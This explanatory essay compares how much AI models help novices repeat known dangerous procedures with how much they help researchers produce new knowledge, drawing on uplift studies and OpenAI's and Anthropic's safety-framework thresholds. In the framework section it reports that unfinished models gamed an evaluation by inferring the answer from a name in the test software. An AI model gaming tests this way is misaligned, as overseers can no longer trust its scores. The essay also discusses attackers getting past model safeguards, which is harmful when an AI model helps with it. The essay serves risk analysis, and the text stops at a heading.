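# Repeating Known Attacks and Producing New Knowledge: What Each Demands of an AI Model

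## What is the difference between repeating a known procedure and producing new knowledge?

A novice may use a large language model to do something that experts have been able to do for decades, which requires the model to pass on what somebody already knows. A research team may bring the same model a problem on which it is still stuck after reading and trying everything its field has to offer. The team needs the model to produce something that nobody knows yet.

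The difference matters for AI safety because some expert skills are dangerous. If passing on expertise is easier for models than adding to it, a model would become dangerous when misused before it became useful for hard research, including research on making AI safe. Whether the two abilities develop in that order depends a good deal on how "known", "new", "novice" and "expert" are defined.

A known procedure is a method that some experts have already carried out successfully, even if no one has written all of it down. New knowledge is a result, method or explanation that no human expert had before.

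Much of what experts know how to do is never written down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two examples from laboratory biology in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). One is skill that is hard to put into words, such as reading the small visual cues that go with the timing of a reaction. The other is the part of a protocol that experienced people pass on by word of mouth. So a procedure that experts know thoroughly can still be hard for an outsider to repeat, and a model that has read everything written about it may still lack part of it.

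### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the internet and other existing tools. A flawless pancake recipe from a chatbot gives almost no uplift, because a search engine can find equally good ones.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express how much a model helps people as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with the model and H is their performance without it. If two of ten home cooks make a successful soufflé using only the internet, and six of another ten succeed with a model's help, U is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model added nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues also want every trial to include a run in which the model works alone, because without one nobody can tell whether a cook worked with the model or merely relayed its answer.

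The ratio is simple but can mislead. A rise from 1 success in 100 to 5 in 100 gives a U of 5, though nearly everyone still fails. The U is only 2 when successes rise from 50 in 100 to 100 in 100, even though everyone now succeeds. Anyone judging a danger would also want the raw numbers.

H also changes over time. Search engines now include AI, and AI writes a growing share of what they find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, therefore warns that people in an "internet-only" comparison group may get help from AI anyway. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for biological and chemical threats, comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT. The same model could show large uplift over the 2021 tools and very little over this year's search engines, and both figures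 would be correct, because the first measures how far AI as a whole has changed what people can do and the second measures what one more release adds.

Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, whereas the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it for help given to people who mean harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, with no human in the comparison. According to the guidelines, a claim about uplift should name the people, the task, the kind of access to AI, the size of the change, the comparison and the period, almost none of which are specified in a claim such as "The model gives dangerous uplift".

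Knowing how to do a task also differs from being able to do it. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) distinguish uplift in knowledge, which might show up as a better written plan, from what they call real uplift, where an untrained person becomes able to perform a complex technical task competently. They concede that the notion "is not well defined" and say it becomes clearer once someone specifies the actor and the actor's resources. They also learned from their pilot study that the choice of task can hide uplift. If most people can do the task with the internet alone, a trial has little room to detect uplift, however good the model is.

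### Novices, experts and the frontier

A novice is a person without training in the field concerned, though perhaps with general scientific schooling. Novices' backgrounds vary between sources. OpenAI's framework counts "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" as a novice. Anthropic worries about people with basic schooling in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The volunteers in the study by Romero-Severson and colleagues had never worked at a laboratory bench, but they were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. A result for any one of these groups may well not hold for a person with no scientific schooling.

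An expert can carry out a field's established procedures unaided. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that expert-level tasks in computer security typically require ten or more years of experience, while apprentice-level tasks require less than one.

The frontier of knowledge is the best that human experts in a field currently know or can do. It belongs to the field as a whole, and most experts fall some way short of it outside their own speciality, so a model can beat experts without passing the frontier. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had gone, within a year, from below world-class experts to comfortably above them on a virology troubleshooting test, even though the scientists were answering questions within their own speciality. The result is impressive, but it shows command of existing knowledge, because whoever wrote the test needed the answers to mark it.

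### Grades of novelty

Novelty comes in degrees, and cake will do to show them.

1. Exact repetition: a home baker follows a tested sponge recipe with the same ingredients, tin and oven temperature.
2. Adaptation to new conditions: the baker moves to a mountain town, where the thinner air makes the batter rise too fast and collapse, and cuts back the baking powder.
3. Combination of known parts: the baker puts a familiar sponge, a familiar custard and a familiar glaze together in one cake.
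4. A new result by known methods: the baker makes forty sponges with a little less sugar each time and finds out how much a particular new flour can do without, a figure nobody had.
5. A new method or concept: someone raises a cake with a chemical reaction for the first time, when every baker until then has relied on yeast or beaten eggs.

Exact repetition always stays inside the frontier of what is known, and new results, methods and concepts always go beyond it. Adaptation and combination can do either. A newcomer to a mountain town who adjusts a recipe for thin air is doing what local bakers have done for generations. A combination of three familiar parts may already be sold in every bakery, or it may be new to everyone. When people argue over whether a model discovered something or "only recombined" what it had read, they are often arguing about an adaptation or a combination, and both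 descriptions can be true.

Novelty is also a poor measure of difficulty. Replacing a heart valve is a known procedure, but it takes a surgeon many years to learn. Counting the beetles in a garden that no one has surveyed produces modest new knowledge and takes only an afternoon. Anyone arguing about the order in which AI models gain abilities therefore cannot assume that producing new knowledge is always harder than repeating a known procedure.

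### New to the user and new to the world

A capability can be new to the person who gains it or new to everyone, and writing about AI risk tends to blur the two. Vaccaro and colleagues, for instance, consider a person who could not do a task at all without the model. H is then zero and U becomes infinite, which they treat as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. By "novel" they mean new to the user, even though thousands of experts may have had the capability for half a century.

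For the research team, H is again zero and U is again infinite, because no one could solve the team's problem without the model. The ratio is therefore the same for a beginner who catches up with the textbook and a team that makes a discovery. To tell them apart, we also need to compare what the user achieved with the model to the best that any expert could already do.

This distinction is the basis for the argument that misuse demands less of a model than hard research does. An attack can do damage even if the method is old, so a model may only need to give the attacker a capability that others already have. But a research team at the limit of its field gains little from a model that explains what the team already knows.

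### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Tasks also differ in how people can tell whether the work is good. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge (most people can see whether a photograph contains a bus), but others are hard to supervise because human judgement of the result is systematically flawed.

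A task's place on this scale doesn't depend on how new it is. An entirely new proof can be crisp because other mathematicians or a computer program can check every line. A letter of condolence follows old conventions, but no one can write down a test for whether it is good.

| | Crisp: people can check success | Fuzzy: no clear criteria of success |
|---|---|---|
| Known: someone has already done it | Assembling a wardrobe from its instructions | Writing a letter of condolence |
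| New: no one has done it before | Finding a shorter route past all of a town's postboxes than anyone has found | Inventing a kind of board game that people will still want to play in twenty years |

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, a test in which a model has to develop new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI measures how accurately each method predicts results that the model has not seen, and grades the novelty of the approach separately. A method can score well on either measure and badly on the other. Accuracy is clear-cut, while novelty is arguably harder to grade precisely because the grader has to judge how far an approach departs from everything that came before.

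The scale matters for reading evidence about AI, because developers can train and test models most easily on tasks with checkable answers. A forum post, *benchmarking real work*, argues that standard tests overstate what models can do because they draw on the kind of task models have practised most. Its only direct support is an impression that models do worse when people mark the work by hand, but the mechanism is plausible. Success at new crisp tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will succeed at new fuzzy ones.

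Few real tasks are purely crisp. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour may produce a clear count of failures, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that it also has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happened. Those decisions are fuzzy, even though the task as a whole looks crisp.

### Alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and how to tell whether they do. Much of the daily work is experimental, with researchers writing code, training models, designing behavioural tests and trying to provoke failures before users run into them.

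People want AI to do this work largely because they expect future systems to surpass the researchers who have to align them. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk he gave after leaving OpenAI, Leike (2024) proposed that humans build an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and revises alignment experiments by itself, rather than try to align a vastly superior system directly. The agent would need to be only slightly better than humans at the job, and aligned well enough for them to trust its work. It would then help to align its successors. Time is another reason. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote that the automation of AI research in general had already begun and might leave people little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

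Such an agent's work would vary in novelty. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage in which humans choose the research directions and measures of success, and agents run experiments to improve on those measures. This mostly requires new results from known methods. In a later stage, the agents themselves would propose the measures and whole new approaches to the problem, which requires new methods and concepts. Humans would then review the work much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant.

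## Why might misuse demand less of a model than useful research does?

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in AI development, when systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity. He is worried about systems that act against people on their own, but misuse raises a similar worry. If models can help amateurs do serious damage years before they can help with hard safety research, people will face the extra danger during those years without the extra help.

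The argument that things will happen in this order has five premises:

1. Some methods that experts already know would do great harm in the hands of someone who wanted to cause it.
2. Most people who would want to use those methods can't, and what they lack is mainly skill.
3. A model that commands what experts know can supply that skill to a novice.
4. Useful research on hard problems, including alignment, has to go beyond what any expert knows.
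5. Models reach the level of existing expertise before they go beyond it.

If all five claims are true, a model becomes dangerous if misused before it becomes useful for hard research. Different people accept different ones, and some who worry a great deal about misuse don't think known methods are the main danger.

### Who holds the premises about misuse

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished two ways AI could make biological weapons more dangerous. Language models mostly widen access by helping more people do what a few can already do. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins, mostly extend what the most skilled groups can do. He expected the two to converge as language models made the design tools easier to use. Developers have since begun adding chat interfaces to such tools. According to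 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the effect on overall risk is unclear, particularly for novices compared with experts.

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) draws the same distinction, between "increased access" and "increased novelty". OpenAI tested access first because language models were then best at synthesising existing text, so it considered information about known threats the most immediate risk. To measure uplift, it therefore gave some participants only the internet and others GPT-4 as well. Graders marked accuracy and innovation separately, so a participant could earn full marks for accuracy with a method experts already knew. OpenAI's judgement was about GPT-4 and what to test first, and didn't imply that later models would be unable to help create new threats.

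A year and a half later, OpenAI was still "more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with" than about entirely new threats, according to Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, makes the fullest case that skill is what most would-be attackers lack. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, points out that destruction on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and he suspects that the two rarely go together. Someone able to make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the discipline or the training. A capable model could break this pattern. It could walk an average person through a long process and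 help whenever something went wrong, much as technical support helps a customer with a broken computer. (Support staff don't have to invent anything to do this.)

Amodei thinks the best objection is that people like this may never choose such an attack, perhaps because it doesn't appeal to them or because it takes months of patience that they don't have even with a model's help. He considers this flimsy protection, because the motive "only has to materialize once".

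Skilled people may be no less inclined to attack than others. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates risk by multiplying the number of people capable of an attack by the rate at which they try and the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic. He puts the yearly rate of trying at about 0.3 per million among capable people with a doctorate in laboratory biology and about 0.03 per million among capable science graduates. By these estimates, the better trained are more likely to try, the opposite of what Amodei suspects.

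Risk still rises steeply in Righetti's model, because the world has about 20 million such graduates and only about 150,000 such biologists. If AI enabled a further 10% of the graduates to do the laboratory work and also helped attackers plan, and no new safeguards were added, his estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. His range for the second figure is wide, from 0.15% to 13%, but the result doesn't depend on any new discovery.

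Skill is also only part of what an attacker needs. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an actor's capabilities to a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs, made of expertise, money, materials, staff and access. AI adds some of the missing rungs, and a given harm becomes feasible once the ladder is tall enough. A reader with no centrifuges or uranium is hardly any closer to a bomb after a model explains enrichment. So the premise that skill is the main obstacle is most plausible for attacks on software, which take place entirely on computers, and least plausible for nuclear weapons.

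Others doubt that known methods are the greatest danger. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, expects much of the danger to come from AI that speeds up science and so makes new weapons possible. The forum post *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) goes further, claiming that in 2026 even a malicious scientist at the cutting edge could not make a pathogen that would wipe out humanity, because nobody has the necessary knowledge. One commenter disagrees and guesses that states have had this ability for decades. If the post is right, though, the worst misuse demands new knowledge, just as research does. The argument about order would then apply only to lesser harms, which could still kill a great many people.

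### Who holds the premises about research

The premise that useful research is much harder has its clearest defence in Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They ask what an AI would have to do to speed up science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. They find four features that make such work hard:

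- There are a great many possible courses of action, and very few of them succeed.
- People can describe the result they want but not the steps that lead to it. (Telling someone to bake a cake is closer to this than giving them exact instructions for one.)
- New obstacles keep turning up that are unlike the earlier ones, and the AI has no training in how to overcome them.
- The work takes a wide range of skills.

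Barnett and Gillen put alignment research in this class. They expect it to need new mathematics, experiments to test the theory, and very large-scale engineering. They do little to support this claim, but their main argument doesn't rely on it.

Their standard for success is also very high. By "doing" science they mean making human researchers obsolete or at least speeding them up dramatically. They have in mind a factor of 30, which would mean the AI did about 97% of the work. They accept that AI can be useful and safe when it writes fairly simple code, but they don't think this would speed research up dramatically, because such an AI couldn't design novel experiments or work out new theories from data. Someone who would be happy to see research go twice as fast can agree with all of this and still reject the premise that useful help has to go beyond the frontier.

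*Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the related claim that an AI able to solve a deep problem that has stumped the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous. The AI itself would be the danger, even without a malicious user. If the claim is true, Carlsmith's sweet spot doesn't exist for the deepest problems in alignment.

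The last premise, that models reach expert level before they surpass it, is the one many people find obvious. Models learn from what people have written, which doesn't include what nobody yet knows. The economist Joshua Gans observes in *A Quest for AI Knowledge* that many AI experts describe language models as tools that recombine existing information rather than generate fundamentally new ideas. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (July 2026) describes "normal science", meaning research within an existing framework, as the main thing AI is good at.

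But developers train models on more than text. They also train them by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and human knowledge doesn't limit what models can learn this way. In parts of mathematics, models have already passed the frontier of human knowledge. A model could in principle pass that frontier in one field while still falling short of an ordinary technician in another.

### The argument in four numbers

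A small model makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. Put skill in some field on a scale, and let

- F be the best that any human expert can do,
- p be the skill that a known procedure demands, which is at most F,
- u be what the user can do with existing tools, including the internet, and
- m be what the AI model can do.

Suppose that a user who has the model reaches whichever is higher, u or m:

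skill with the model = max(u, m)

Suppose F = 90, p = 70 and m = 75. These numbers, like those in the examples that follow, are illustrative, not measured. The model raises a novice with u = 20 to 75, which is past the line at 70, so it is dangerous in the novice's hands. It doesn't raise the ceiling of a leading laboratory with u = 90, because the laboratory is already above the model's level.

The laboratory's ceiling rises only when m passes 90. While m is between 70 and 90, the model therefore adds danger without helping at the frontier. This range is F − p, or 20 points. It is wider if the procedure is easier, and only 2 points if the procedure is so hard that only the best laboratories can manage it (p = 88). How long m stays in the range also depends on how fast models improve. Crossing 20 points takes a year at 20 points a year, and four months at 60.

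### Changing one assumption at a time

The argument looks solid with these numbers, but it is quite sensitive to the assumptions behind them. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

| Change (all numbers illustrative) | The novice | The laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches 75 and needs 70: succeeds | Stays at 90 |
| The novice loses 30 points in using the model | Reaches 45 and needs 70: fails | Stays at 90 |
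| Defences raise p to 80 | Reaches 75 and needs 80: fails | Stays at 90 |
| The laboratory is short of hours, not skill | Succeeds | Stays at 90 but finishes more projects |
| The laboratory's expert needs a skill from the next field | Succeeds | Goes from 20 to 75 in that field |
| The model adds 20 points to anyone's skill | Reaches 40 and needs 70: fails | Reaches 110 |

#### The novice gets less out of the model

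Elicitation loss is the gap between what a model could contribute and what its user gets out of it. Novices probably lose more than experts do, because users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor who has recorded oral histories of cold-war bioweapons programmes, gives this explanation in the article *Bio hazards*.

Unwritten know-how adds to the loss, but some kinds add more than others. Sandbrink expects AI to help with know-how that people could put into words and with knowledge that comes from combining several specialities, but to help little with physical skills, such as handling laboratory instruments.

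If the novice loses enough points more than the laboratory does, the order reverses. A novice who loses 30 points needs a model at 100 to reach 70, while a laboratory that loses only 5 points can use a model at 96 to reach 91, past the old frontier. Misuse comes first only if the novice's loss exceeds the laboratory's by less than F − p. So it matters who takes part in a trial and how much help they get. In its 2024 study, OpenAI taught participants how to get the most out of a model and avoid common mistakes, so it measured something closer to m than an untrained user would reach alone.

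#### Defences make the procedure harder

A method that worked last year may fail once someone repairs a software flaw or a supplier starts checking its customers. If p rises from 70 to 80, a model at 75 is no longer enough, and the defenders are safe from this novice until models pass 80. If p rises above 90, no known method works any more, and the attacker, like a researcher, has to find a new one.

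A commenter on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* objects that in computer security the benefits can come before the harms, because defenders can use the same models. Defenders who get a new model even slightly before everyone else can find the flaws first and repair them. The commenter argues that nobody has shown why this couldn't happen in other fields. This is a fair point, but people can repair software and distribute the new version far more quickly than they can vaccinate a population.

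#### The laboratory is short of hours

Staff time, as well as skill, limits what a laboratory can do. Say a project takes 1,000 hours, and 600 of them go on work that a model at 75 can do. If the model takes negligible time, the project takes the staff 400 hours, and they finish two and a half projects in the time that one used to take. Each project may still produce something new, because the staff do the part that needs a 90, but the laboratory can't do harder work than it could before.

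This is also why Barnett and Gillen's factor of 30 is so hard to reach. Staff time on the project would have to fall from 1,000 hours to about 33. If one task took 100 hours and only people could do it, the gain could not exceed a factor of 10, however fast everything else went.

#### The expert is a novice in the next field

Experts in one field often lack knowledge of others. According to one explanation, which Sandbrink recounts, a Japanese doomsday cult's weapons programme failed because its chief scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood something basic about bacteria. Honest researchers have the same kind of gaps. A chemist at 90 in chemistry may be at 20 in statistics, and a model at 75 could bring her statistics up to a good professional standard. Together they might well produce a new result, even though the model contributed only what statisticians already knew.

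This case is the strongest objection to the premise that useful help must go beyond the frontier, because a model can help people produce new knowledge without contributing any itself. Help with what is already known may even change which problems people choose. In Gans's economic model, AI gives scientists more precise answers within well-understood areas, and under some conditions this encourages them to take on more novel projects. The result is theoretical, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

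#### The model adds to skill instead of replacing it

Taking the higher of u and m implies that the least skilled gain the most. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, thinks the evidence suggests that people in the middle do. In a January 2026 interview with Moulange, the podcast host Robert Wiblin suggested an S-shaped curve relating expertise to the chance of success. People with little expertise fail even with good advice, and those with a lot succeed without it. The curve is steep in between, so a little help there raises the chance of success a lot.

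The position of the curve depends on the task. Novices may gain the most on a fairly easy task, but Wiblin suggested that for something no one has ever done, perhaps only a state programme would be close enough to success for AI to make the difference.

In a simple version of this idea, the model adds 20 points to the user's own skill. A novice goes from 20 to 40, still far short of what an attack requires. A half-trained person goes from 55 to 75, which is enough, and a laboratory goes from 90 to 110, well past the frontier. The same model that makes the half-trained person dangerous therefore also helps research. Much of the original argument thus depends on the assumption that a model replaces its user's skill, which seems right for a novice who follows instructions but wrong for a researcher who argues with the model about a half-finished idea.

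### How much error each can tolerate

The discussion so far concerns how good a model has to be at its best. Misuse also seems to tolerate more frequent errors than research does.

An attacker may be content with one success among many failures. If each attempt has an illustrative 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

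Sandbrink adds that AI could raise this figure without making anyone more skilled, because more people may try the work if it looks more achievable.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Heidecke told Axios that OpenAI's safeguards needed to be close to perfect, and that neither 99% nor even one failure in 100,000 would be good enough. If people made a million malicious requests, for example, a safeguard that missed one in 100,000 would let ten through.

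But independence is a strong assumption, because a hundred people who ask the same model the same question may all get the same wrong answer. In the extreme case they all succeed or all fail, and the chance of at least one success stays at 1%. An attacker who fails may also run out of money or get arrested.

Long procedures also make the attacker more likely to fail. As another illustration, if a procedure has ten steps and each goes right 90% of the time, the whole thing works only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). In OpenAI's 2024 study, participants who missed an early step got no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task, because those steps couldn't work without it.

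Multiplication also compounds a model's help across steps. If a novice gets each step right 60% of the time, all ten steps of a procedure succeed about 0.6% of the time. A model that raises each step to 90% has a U of only 1.5 on any one step but about 58 on the whole procedure, so a test of single steps can make a model look much less helpful than it is.

Being able to retry a failed step also helps. If people who succeed at each step 90% of the time get one retry per step, they complete each step 99% of the time and the whole procedure about 90% of the time. But they have to notice that a step has failed, and novices may not.

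When results are easy to check, research can tolerate a great deal of error, and misuse loses its supposed advantage. A mathematician who asks for 100 independent attempts at a proof, each with a 1% chance of being right, has a 63% chance of getting at least one correct proof, the same chance of success as an attacker with the same odds and number of attempts. A proof-checking program can discard the wrong proofs, and a failed proof, unlike a failed attack, doesn't risk alerting the police.

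When nobody can check the results properly, later research can end up relying on errors. Suppose 80 of 100 research claims are right, and reviewers accept every correct claim but catch only half of the errors. They accept 90 claims, of which 10, or one in nine, are wrong. If a later project relies on five of the accepted claims, the chance that all five are right is only about 55%. These figures are also illustrative, and they treat the errors as independent, which is optimistic. On tasks that are hard to supervise, reviewers tend to share the same blind spots, so the next reviewer is likely to miss the same errors.

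Undetected errors are a serious problem for alignment research. An experiment can expose a bad idea for improving a measurable score, but a mistaken conclusion that a model is safe may go unnoticed until people have relied on it. Attackers can usually tell in the end that they have failed, while alignment researchers often can't. So tolerance of error depends less on whether the aim is harm or discovery than on whether people can see their failures.

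### The hidden premises

Among other things, the five premises assume, without saying so, that a single number can describe how capable a model is. Suppose a model scores 95 in algebra, 75 in explaining laboratory methods and 40 in judging what an experiment means. When abilities are this uneven, whether a model becomes dangerous or useful first depends partly on what developers choose to train.

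The forum post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses a proposal by Greenblatt and Stastny to speed up the skills that alignment research needs, including the ability to deal with messy conceptual questions, without advancing general capabilities too much. The post argues that this is a bad idea. But if it is possible at all, people have some choice about the order in which AI capabilities arrive.

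The premises also don't account for developers' ability to treat users differently. If a model refuses to help with weapons and an attacker can't get around the refusal, m is lower for the attacker than for the laboratory. The argument applies to attackers who get past a model's safeguards or use a model that has none.

Beyond this, the conclusion needs several things to be true that only evidence can settle:

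- Novices get most of what a model could give them, and they can obtain whatever else an attack requires.
- Known methods of attack keep working, because defenders don't raise p as fast as models improve.
- Models help novices mainly by standing in for skill, and they do little to extend the skill of people at the frontier.
- What holds up the most valuable research is the limit of human knowledge, more than a shortage of hours or of expertise from neighbouring fields.
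- People can't cheaply check the research results that matter most.
- The gap between expert practice and the frontier is wide enough, and models cross it slowly enough, for the order to make a practical difference.

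## How do developers' safety frameworks separate known threats from new ones?

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish known threats from new ones in their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what precautions it will take when a model has them. The companies usually announce when a model reaches one of the framework's capability levels, which provides dates that are essential to the argument about order.

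OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. Self-improvement means speeding up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. A model at High would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at Critical could open up a "qualitatively new" way of causing such harm, one with "no ready precedent". This second version of the framework, from April 2025, is the current one, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

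OpenAI also uses "new" in a weaker sense. It tracks a danger only if the danger is "net new", meaning the attacker could not have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. A novice's copy of a decades-old weapon is net new because the novice could not have made it with those tools. The Critical level is meant for threats that are new to the world, although its detailed definitions don't always require that.

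### Biological and chemical weapons

A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if the help it gives novices, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". It reaches Critical if it can either help an expert "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" or run laboratory equipment and complete the whole process of making "a regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention.

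OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, shortens the two levels to "novice pursuing a known pathogen" and "expert pursuing a novel pathogen". This shorthand leaves out the second route to Critical, in which a model does all the laboratory work by itself. Because regulated threats are mostly known, a model that could do this would be at Critical even if it never made anything new.

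Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has separate thresholds for "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the non-novel threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe.

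A model crosses the second threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes. Using the best AI models of 2023, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to take a new weapon from design to use. A model past the threshold would let the team do this without the specialist. The threshold covers only weapons that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

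The weapon in this definition is new, but a few hundred people already have the skill required. In terms of the four numbers, the model needs an m close to F, the best that any human expert can do, but doesn't need to exceed it. OpenAI's wording doesn't specify how much of the novelty has to come from the model. An expert might develop a new threat using help that specialists in a neighbouring field would find routine. So a model could reach either company's "new" level in biology without producing new knowledge itself.

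The companies also respond differently to the upper level. Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those for known weapons and will extend them to more kinds of use. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at Critical needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified them.

#### Testing for each level

OpenAI can test for High with questions that experts have already answered. For one test, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used and wrote 156 questions about what goes wrong in them. Twelve other experts took the test, and the score at their 80th percentile was 36.4%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, even with refusals counted as wrong answers.

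Testing for Critical is harder because no experts know the answers. OpenAI therefore asks models to predict unpublished laboratory results. In one test, Astra received data on how about half of 411 small changes to a well-studied human protein had affected its function, and had to predict the effects of others. It scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI had set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, though it admits that such thresholds are difficult to set. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four current tests for Critical.

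These measures are indirect, because a model might be good at predicting how a harmless protein behaves but poor at designing a weapon, or the reverse. Tests can also give away information about their answers. OpenAI retired an earlier test partly because some unfinished versions of the model had inferred, from a name in the test's software, that exactly one of the five candidates was correct.

Turner quotes descriptions of further exploratory tests for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor released in November. In one, the model estimates whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis, using 21 results from seven academics. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, which is relevant to the second route to Critical.

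### Cybersecurity

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

Critical again has two routes. The first involves zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, and exploits, which are working ways to attack through a flaw. A model reaches Critical if, without human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. It also does so if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a high-level goal. ("Hardened" systems are ones that their owners have specially protected against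 attack.)

Novelty separates High from Critical less cleanly in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that discovers an unreported flaw has already found something new, and automated discovery is part of High. A model can reach Critical by either of two routes. One is finding zero-days, where Critical differs from High mostly in requiring more and better-defended targets and no human help. A zero-day is often a new result reached by known methods. The other route is devising a novel strategy, which comes closer to a new method.

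The user also matters less. On the first route to Critical in biology, an expert still has to work with the model, but in cybersecurity, a model at Critical works without guidance, so a novice who got past the safeguards might only have to choose the target. The pairing of novices with known threats and experts with new ones therefore no longer holds, because u hardly matters when m is high enough for the model to do everything itself.

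### AI research

Neither of OpenAI's levels for AI self-improvement mentions known or new threats. High means that the model's effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This is close to the case of the laboratory short of hours, because the researchers get more done even though the assistant may have no original ideas.

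Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or the pace of results. The pace would qualify if progress equivalent to a new generation of models took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and if this continued for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

Anthropic has a single threshold, which its models can meet in two ways. The first is being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, and automated research must plausibly account for much of it. Anthropic compares this rate with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest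 sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because each year's gains multiply those of the year before. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power in a year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a doubled rate would produce in one year. Doubling the amount of research work might produce much less. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant twice the progress, not twice its researchers' productivity, after readers noticed that the earlier wording could mean either.

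Both companies set these levels because fast AI research could be dangerous. Neither asks whether a model's ideas are new, although a superhuman research scientist would presumably have new ideas, and neither measures how useful a model is for alignment research or for science outside AI. A model can be a great help without reaching these levels. For example, GPT-6 Astra fixed about 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve, but OpenAI still placed this result below its provisional threshold for High.

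### Which levels have models reached?

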